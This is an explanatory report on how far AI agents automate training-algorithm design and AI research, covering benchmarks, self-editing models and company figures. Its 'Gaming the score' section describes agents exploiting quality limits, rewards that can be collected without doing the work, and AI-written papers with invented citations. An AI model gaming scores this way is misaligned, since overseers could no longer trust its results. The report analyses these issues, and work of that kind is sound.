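As with the older searches, improvements found under the ten-minute limit in *Auto-Research Arena* may not hold up in longer runs. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six winning programs, two each from the searches for less training time, less text and fewer updates, and trained them for an hour alongside the starting program. At first they did very well. One reached a given quality after 30 minutes and about 1.0 billion tokens, while the starting program needed nearly 48 minutes and 1.8 billion. But by then the faster program had lowered its learning rate almost to zero, which suits a short run but limits progress in a longer one. After an hour, all six were worse than the starting program.

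The ideas from the short searches held up better than the programs. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and asked for a better model of the same size, this time with an hour of training per candidate. The agent combined and simplified several of them, and bits per byte fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112. This is fairly good evidence that the short searches had found something useful. However, the test used the same kind of text and a model of 50 million weights, far smaller than any commercial language model. The gain also depended on people, who collected the ideas and set a new goal with a longer run.

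### How often agents change the algorithm itself

*AI4AI-Bench* separates tuning from algorithm design more directly. Chi and colleagues collected ten research projects, each using a different type of training or model-building method. An agent has four hours on one chip to rewrite the code, and it can check its ideas with a quick, rough test. The researchers then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test the agent never had access to. They run and score the original code the same way, so the only difference is the agent's edits.

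The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. An uninformative model gets 0, the original method gets 0.1 and a perfect result gets 1. Above the original method, the score is

s = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ* − φ_b)

where φ(x) is the agent's result, φ_b is the original method's and φ* is the best possible. One task removes 70% of a language model's weights while trying to keep its predictions accurate. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of next words the model is still hesitating between, and a perfect score is 1. The original method gives 53.4 and the best agent got 13.0. On the logarithmic scale used for this task, that is a fall from 3.98 to 2.56 with 0 as the goal, or 36% of the distance, for a score of 0.42.

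Most results were much lower. The average over 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made the method worse or produced no usable model. On ordinary fine-tuning of a coding model, only two of the 29 combinations beat the original, and the better of the two beat it by about one percentage point.

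One task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also raises the averages a lot. Without it, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205. The original method for this task uses reinforcement learning and solves 17% of the test boards. Several agents reached 100% by dropping reinforcement learning. They generated boards, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves. The rules allowed this, and a sensible engineer might well have done the same. But the approach works only where a program can already calculate the right answer, so it isn't a better algorithm for reinforcement learning.

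Chi and colleagues had another language model sort 263 submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only settings such as the length of training, the learning rate or the number of trainable weights. The other 122, or 46%, changed how the model learns: its objective, the signal it learns from, its update rule or its data. These submissions scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may not explain the higher scores.

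Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks, strongly affected what agents attempted. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the rise in score came from agents completing the task more often, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest levels.

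These results count against the idea that current agents will replace algorithm designers, but they don't show that people would have done better. *AI4AI-Bench* has no human competitors, so it can test whether an agent improves on existing work but not whether a team that includes people would improve on the agent. Four hours is also a short time to improve a method that its developers already use, and a perfect score is impossible on some tasks because no model can predict ordinary text with a perplexity of 1.

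### Post-training in ten hours

PostTrainBench covers a larger part of the job and leaves more choices to the agent. The agent gets one graphics processor and ten hours to raise a base model's score on a given benchmark. The base model can continue text but can't yet follow instructions well, and the agent chooses the data and training method itself. The test uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, health, open-ended writing and calling software functions. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which post-training by the models' developers made less difference, so science questions, for instance, count about three times as much as function calls.

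Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents written workflows, based on the experience of human engineers, that explained how to check data, which training software to use, how to test a model and what to record after each round. GPT-5.4 scored 23.21 without the workflows and 26.94 with them. On one base model, removing only the training instructions lowered the score from 32.6 to 20.2, below the 26.7 that the agent reached with no workflows. The agent still ran every experiment, but engineers had put part of their judgement into its instructions, which is human design at a higher level. People may not need to supply the same advice again.

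Newer systems do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that gives agents a library of more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. The system scored 39.02 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In an ordinary coding harness, GLM-5.2 scored 31.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.23. The untrained base models scored 7.53 and the developers' official versions scored 51.14, so TrainExplorer closed 72% of the gap.

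That comparison favors the agents in one way, because they could train a separate model for each benchmark, while the official models are general assistants. This probably explains why TrainExplorer beat the official models at calling functions, 92.00 to 85.00, since learning the required format helps a lot on that task. On competition mathematics, TrainExplorer scored 11.39 and the official models scored 29.17. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because they were limited to ten hours on one processor and the official models' developers weren't.

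Small score differences between systems deserve little trust here. *TrainExplorer* reports a score of 19.00 for plain GPT-5.4, while Yu and colleagues measured 23.21 with the same model and coding tool. This 4.21-point gap is larger than the 3.73 points that AutoTrainess added.

PostTrainBench is also weaker than *AI4AI-Bench* as evidence about unseen problems. In AutoTrainess, the agent runs the real benchmark after each round and looks at 15 of its questions with the correct answers. The agent has instructions to screen its training data for leaks, but repeatedly adjusting its method to one test can still produce a method that works best on that test.

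### Gaming the score

An agent can raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. It ranges from copying test answers into the training data, which is clearly cheating, to exploiting a badly chosen goal without breaking any rules.

*Auto-Research Arena* gives clear examples of agents exploiting a target without breaking the rules. Its quality limit of 1.05 bits per byte was meant to stop agents from ruining the model to make it smaller. In a shorter trial, the simplest harness produced a model with 18.9 million weights that scored 1.0497, just inside the limit. When Chen, Ge and colleagues relaxed the limit to 2.0, the model shrank to 0.69 million weights and scored 1.9963. The agent gave up nearly all the quality it was allowed to lose, so in practice the researchers' limit determined the quality of the result. The programs that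 won at ten minutes lost at an hour for a similar reason.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, tried to catch bad scores during the research itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 direct the reinforcement learning of a model that repairs software. For each problem the model makes several attempts, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average μ and spread σ:

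A = (r − μ) / σ

Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the spread is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This often happens in software repair, where all the attempts may fail. The agent's final reward therefore gave 1 point for passing hidden tests, up to 0.1 for following instructions, 0.1 for searching the code before editing it and 0.15 for running tests after an edit.

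The difference between 0.1 and 0.15 matters because it prevents ties. Suppose four attempts all fail, two of which searched first and two of which tested afterwards. If each habit gets a reward of 0.1, all four attempts receive the same reward and there is no signal. If testing gets 0.15 instead, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, and A is −1 for the first pair and +1 for the second. An earlier version of the reward used equal values and produced many such ties. Adjusting the reward in this way is algorithm design, but it also creates a new way to game the score, because a model can collect points for running tests without repairing anything.

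EvoTrainer deals with this risk by checking behaviour as well as scores. The agent writes new diagnostic tools when it can't explain a result with the existing ones, and Chen, Shi and colleagues report that these checks kept high-scoring but invalid versions from advancing. People also approved every training run and confirmed which versions to keep.

The final model repaired 38.16% of 77 held-out problems on average, compared with 33.77% for the best method built by engineers on the same team and 30.19% with no reinforcement learning. This is one of the few direct comparisons with human designers, but the agent's lead amounts to about three problems and comes from a single training seed. People might also be able to improve on the engineers' method with the same budget.

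Hiding the final test is a simpler defence. In *AI4AI-Bench* the agent submits only code and never sees its score on the final test. But the full final test would have taken longer than the agent's four-hour budget allowed, so some of the quick tests draw on the same collection of examples, and the agent may have seen some of the final questions.

### Writing a whole paper

The AI Scientist chooses its own research problem, while the agents in all of these tests are given one. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates research ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, and turns the results into a paper. The system explores several versions of an experiment at once and continues from the best.

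The researchers submitted three of the AI system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do beforehand. The paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked.

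The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would be accepted. The AI Scientist had one of its three accepted. The main conference accepts 32%, and the team's own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for it. People set the workshop's theme as the topic and picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but they did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers along with many others, at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones, which takes research judgement.

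Yamada and colleagues also built an automatic reviewer that could in principle take over selecting papers. Its decisions matched the conference's about as well as human reviewers' decisions matched one another. However, it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier study. The team also used this reviewer to show that the system's papers get better as the underlying models improve. The trend may be real, but scores from such a lenient reviewer are weak evidence for it, and a system optimized for those scores could easily game them.

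The workshop took place in 2025, so the experiment understates what a similar system could do with the models of late 2026, but it still describes the problem usefully. Common faults included undeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea and invented citations. Finding the last two takes almost as much care as doing the work.

### Editing the weights directly

In two experiments from November 2026, a language model reads the weights of another network, or its own, works out what is wrong and writes new weights itself, without a training algorithm. If this worked widely, some of the work of training would become more like repairing a program.

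On 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, with practice problems in mathematics and up to 50 rounds of test runs. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this to two of the small model's layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on a test of following instructions, a different kind of task from the practice problems, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

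Most of this improvement came from reducing one fault, repetition that kept answers from finishing. The share of mathematics answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. When the researchers tried the same thing on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, the best result was a rise from 6.8% to 7.7%. Astra could help the earlier model use an ability it already had, but the experiment gives no evidence that Astra could add a new one.

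Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues, described a model with 27 billion weights that edited itself. The researchers gave the model access to its own weights, marked answers to practice problems and a way to run itself to test an edit. Its best edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. In a second experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the model until it solved almost nothing. The model restored the copy to over 80% of its original accuracy on image problems without training it further or looking at the original weights.

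Most of the sessions brought no improvement, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom. Three of the eight sessions under the main procedure produced edits, with gains of 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the model withdrew its edit in the other five. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. The largest gain took accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems, with eight answers to each. A gain of that size is unlikely to be luck, even as the best of three. Smaller models from the same family all failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them.

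In both experiments, people chose the goal, the practice problems and the final test, while the model could choose which weights to change. Both focused mainly on mathematics. These accounts describe no comparison between the edits and an equal amount of ordinary training, so it isn't clear that editing is the better use of computing time. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the MIT team has published complete logs, which should make that experiment easier to check. As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the self-editing result.

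## How much of the algorithm work inside AI companies do machines do now?

Public tests give an agent a fixed problem and a few hours to solve it. Inside AI companies, agents help build the next commercial model with far more computing power, and researchers decide every day which tasks to give them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published figures on this work in 2026. Almost all of these figures come from the companies measuring themselves, and outsiders can check very few of them.

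### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. People also set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a system.

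On 18 November, OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finish a task on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks include much more than algorithm design. In the September report, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

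Success depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give further figures from the November report:

| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
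| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Communication and analysis are broad phases of research, so they may overlap with the narrower rows. Monitoring a run means watching for problems, such as a rising error, and doesn't change the training algorithm. Building environments is much closer to algorithm design, because in reinforcement learning the environment supplies the tasks and rewards, which determine much of the objective. Agents succeeded at this on their own less than a third of the time. No row isolates the choice of an objective, architecture or update rule, so the table doesn't measure how well agents do the central part of the job.

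Agents also fail at many short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the same quantity on benchmark tasks and calls it a time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours on those tasks in early 2026.

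Naam concludes that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real research, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These figures are rough, because he estimated the latest models' time horizons from their general capability scores. Part of the gap comes from METR's task times, which describe a generally skilled programmer. An expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster, so a 90-minute task on METR's scale could take a member of staff 9 minutes. Even a full tenfold correction would leave a factor of three or four.

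### When staff change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Such a change could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. In March, a hypothetical team gives its agents 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The agents finish 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so they complete 16 + 8 = 24 tasks out of 100. By October the team has learned what agents are good at, and it gives them 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The same agents now complete 40 + 5 = 45, so the success rate has nearly doubled, about as much as OpenAI's did.

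The distortion can also hide progress. Suppose the agents improve to 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and the team responds by giving them 5 easy tasks and 95 hard ones. They succeed at 33 of the 100. Their success rate on hard tasks has tripled, but their overall rate has risen by only nine percentage points.

There are signs of both effects at OpenAI. Between January and August, researchers greatly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. Agents later had their highest success rates on these two kinds of work, so this shift would raise the average. Researchers also began to give agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it, although sorting tasks by length removes some of that effect. OpenAI could measure how much the agents themselves improved by giving each new model the same set of old tasks. Some of the improvement is probably real,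 since newer models also do better on public tests with fixed tasks, but how much is uncertain.

### What share of the work is this?

A success rate covers only the tasks that agents are given, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean that they do 46% of the research. If a team has 100 tasks, gives 40 to agents and gets 20 back finished, the agents have a success rate of 50% but do 20% of the work.

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people, so the share would be zero if "led" meant working without any human involvement.

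At Google, AI's measured share of the work depends heavily on the measure used. AI writes more than 75% of the working code at Google DeepMind, according to Google's October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, which is covered in another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). But staff handed over only 7.5% of code changes completely to AI in April and 11.9% in September. People still had to correct about 88% of changes, and a person reviews every change before release. Both measures can be accurate because an engineer can let an agent write a hundred lines and then rewrite the five that decide whether an experiment is valid.

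Google has since described agents doing something closer to the whole outer loop. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, said in November that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in some parts of the research process, agents test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. Google wants the agents' part to grow. How much this matters depends on how large that part is now and on who chooses the hypotheses. Google still has no automatic process that produces the next Gemini.

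### Who had the ideas

For its November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. Those who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited every idea they named for either model to people. Those who worked on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, did the same for GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

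The second pre-training researcher's account shows how hard it is to divide the credit, because an idea that fails until somebody changes it is only part of a working algorithm. If agents now write the code, they may also make many small design decisions that nobody remembers as ideas. The researchers were also recalling their own contributions, and people tend to remember their own work better than an assistant's. Their answers are still good evidence that people chose the broad directions, since those choices are harder to overlook.

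Staff also think they have better research judgement than the agents. Some complained of "AI slop", poor machine-made work that people have to check closely before using in larger experiments. TechRadar adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. One pre-training researcher claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

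OpenAI's usage records offer only weak support for these opinions. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced, but a decision to abandon an architecture may take one sentence, while the code for testing it runs to thousands of lines. Planning also took little of people's own time in Owen's interviews.

### OpenAI's High level for self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. It is the first model available outside the company to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The level above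 it, Critical, requires fully automated AI research.

OpenAI asked its staff to make almost the same comparison. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But the sample is small, and the researchers were comparing a tool they use every day with an arrangement they had to imagine.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the GPT-6.2 system card, the document in which OpenAI explains its assessment. The card describes five tests of self-improvement:

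- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference program, with the same output.
- NanoGPT asks the model to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite sets the same kind of post-training job as PostTrainBench.
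- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to build a model from competition data, then ranks its predictions against reference solutions.

The NanoGPT test is nearly the reverse of Karpathy's loop, because it sets a fixed quality target and scores the time taken to reach it. Mowshowitz called the improvement on this test a huge jump. He thought the five tests were too few to give a good picture by themselves, but good enough when combined with the company's own experience of using the model.

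People supply the problem and the measure of success, as in the public tests, so the results are much better evidence about writing code, tuning and finding faults than about choosing what to work on. This fits the definition of the High level, which describes an engineer's assistant. A model can reach that level while people still come up with nearly all the main ideas, which matches what OpenAI's researchers said about GPT-6.2 Astra.

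The change since the summer is still considerable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. The Decoder reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly vague prompt. Sol had also scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined self-improvement tests. OpenAI's standard was a good engineer's usefulness across the company, which completing one such project did not establish.

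### More activity, but how much more progress?

The clearest increases are in activity. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June they had done less than people. Infobae reports that agent time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by then. Code per contributor is several times what it was before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

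To see whether this produces better models faster, researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, finds 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's article on the November report. That is only 17% faster, and some of the difference may come from the different versions of the index or the different periods.

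A small change in this trend can still matter. Naam says that on METR's tasks, a gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, gaining 14 points a year multiplies the horizon by about 7 annually, while gaining 16.4 points multiplies it by almost 10. Progress was already fast before agents did most of the coding, and on the index it has sped up only a little since.

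Google's own index, which combines 92 tests, gives a similar result. It has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace is not statistically significant. Argon did better than the trend predicted, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. The safety report, which relied on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole.

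Kavukcuoglu was more enthusiastic in a Financial Times interview on 30 November, crediting recursive self-improvement with speeding up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He also insisted that human oversight remained essential. New models may have changed the situation since October. But the safety report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, while Kavukcuoglu appears to use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI help in building later models.

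The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that means 80% of the increase in speed, the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

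METR is independent, but Naam says that Anthropic made it remove the most convincing evidence from its published report. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic was also catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail. Epoch now gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra almost the same score, and a company that copies known methods can improve faster than the leader for a while. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, and its interval includes 2. Naam describes Anthropic as expecting AI to double the company's pace of progress soon, which suggests that even after Fable 5.2 it did not claim to have reached a doubling.

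Another measure is how well models predict text before post-training, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published for the company's models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The improvement roughly coincides with the rise of coding agents, but computing power was growing too. The measure also excludes the effects of post-training and relies on a small amount of test text. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

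Activity can grow so much faster than output partly because agents speed up some steps of research much more than others. Suppose a ten-week project spends four weeks on writing code, three on training runs, and three on planning and interpreting results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 0.4 weeks and the whole project takes 6.4, so the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only bring it down to six weeks. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, noting that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and that computing power also limits progress.

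Extra activity can also be less useful. A researcher who can run only ten experiments will pick the ten most promising, so if agents make it possible to run a hundred, the other ninety will be weaker on average. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total. A model released in November also depends on ideas that researchers tested months earlier, so the newest experiments may not have affected the index yet. Progress may also get harder every year, in which case the agents' work may be keeping the trend from slowing down.

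OpenAI's staff value the agents somewhere between these extremes. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. If output rose in proportion to headcount, 60 people with agents would produce as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The true figure is probably lower, because a team that loses 40% of its people rarely loses 40% of its output, and the survey's question was hypothetical.

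## Which advances in training would have to come first?

OpenAI's staff still thought they judged ideas better than their agents did. To design training algorithms without help, agents would need that skill and several others. Five matter most: research judgement, credit assignment over long projects, continual learning, sample efficiency, and evaluations that remain informative after a system has been heavily optimized to score well on them. Researchers disagree about whether any of these requires a new idea or whether more computing power and steady engineering will be enough.

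### Research judgement

An agent without research judgement can still write code and run experiments, but it has no good way to choose a problem or to decide whether an idea deserves another month of work. Models would usually learn such a skill through practice, but practising research takes a lot of computation. A model learning mathematics can check thousands of answers with little computation, while a training run may take days to give one result. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments, mostly on small language models. They took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. Experiments that used reinforcement learning on a coding model with 7 billion weights averaged about 407 hours.

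Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well language models can guess a result before anyone runs the experiment. They took a middling solution from each of eight past competitions in building predictive models. Three language models each proposed four changes to every solution, then two further changes to each of the four new versions, which produced 288 ideas. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, in ways that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. They ran each idea once, for at most 15 minutes, and kept 269 after dropping 19 because of failed runs or unusable predictions.

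Five models then received the task, the current code and score, the idea and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. Their main measure was R², the square of the correlation between predicted and real changes. It is 1 if the predictions separate good ideas from bad ones perfectly and 0 if they are no help. The slope of the fitted line, ideally 1, shows whether the predicted changes are large enough.

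| Predicting model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from R². If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first brings, on average, √R² times the gain of the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this is √0.49 = 0.7. An agent that could do only one run would therefore get, on average, about 70% of the available gain by testing Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea, and about a third by testing Kimi K3's.

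Every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. For the dog-breed task, Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights as a harmful change, and Opus 5.5 predicted that it would lower the score by 1.29σ, but it raised the score by 1.00σ.

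More thinking time helped the three strongest models (Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 to 0.49) and did little for the other two. Seeing the code change helped the same three. There were also two checks for possible distortions in the results. In the first, two models implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other, so the idea usually mattered more than which model coded it. In the second, models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of others.

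The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether an engineer would do better or worse than 0.49. It also ran each idea only once, so the effect of luck is unknown. Half of the ideas were meant to do harm, but a real search mostly compares ideas that somebody hopes will help, which may be harder to tell apart. Above all, predicting the result of a 15-minute run is much easier than knowing whether a line of research will produce useful results after six months.

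An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested both people and models on which of two ideas from published papers had worked better. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, and a trained version of GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time. That is a difference of seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. The evidence that training helped is stronger. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy was close to chance before the researchers trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and 77% afterwards.

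Wang and colleagues got a similar improvement without changing any weights, by showing Claude Opus 5 the records of past experiments and asking it to rank new ones. Across five settings, the average rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting they tried 13 language models, and the weakest model with the records did better than the strongest without them. Access to earlier results may therefore matter more than a model's general ability, at least for ranking small changes to a known system.

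Better choices of what to try next improve research agents, but so far only slightly. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had an agent write 15 candidate solutions at each step and a language model choose which one to run. Over 20 machine-learning tasks, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. An impractical version that ran every candidate and kept the one with the best validation score reached only 0.748. So even near-perfect choice of the next step raises scores only a little in day-long tasks, though judgement should matter more when a wrong choice wastes months.

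A convincing test would give an agent and a group of experienced researchers the same budget and the same list of possible projects, at the scale a company normally works at. Each side would choose which projects to pursue and when to drop them, while other people and agents did the work for both. The agent would pass if its choices led to training algorithms at least as good as the researchers', over enough projects to rule out luck.

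### Credit assignment over long projects

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a result. If a three-week project produces a better training algorithm, the cause might be the original idea, a bug fix on day four or the decision on day nine to abandon half of the experiments. An agent that can't tell which of these helped will repeat its mistakes along with its good decisions. Its ability to diagnose problems will suffer first, followed by its ability to choose what to do next.

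Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole attempt one reward. EvoTrainer, for example, scored each attempt by comparing it with others in a group, and training normally applies such a score to every step. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, Zhang (2026) notes that a wrong action at the third turn then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, an attempt averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or pieces of text. A verdict of success or failure provides at most one bit of information about the whole attempt, and only about 0.08 bits on average if 1% of attempts succeed.

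Some arithmetic shows what this means for research. Say that trying an idea on a small model first raises a project's chance of success from 49.5% to 50.5%. An observer who sees only successes and failures needs this many projects of each kind to detect the difference:

n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcome when projects succeed half the time, 0.01 is the difference in success rates, and the numbers in brackets allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect. At three weeks per project, the two groups would take about 4,500 years of work. A company can run many projects at once and use the same projects as evidence about other decisions. Large effects are much easier to find, since a 20-point difference needs only about 100 projects of each kind, but most steps in a long project have small effects.

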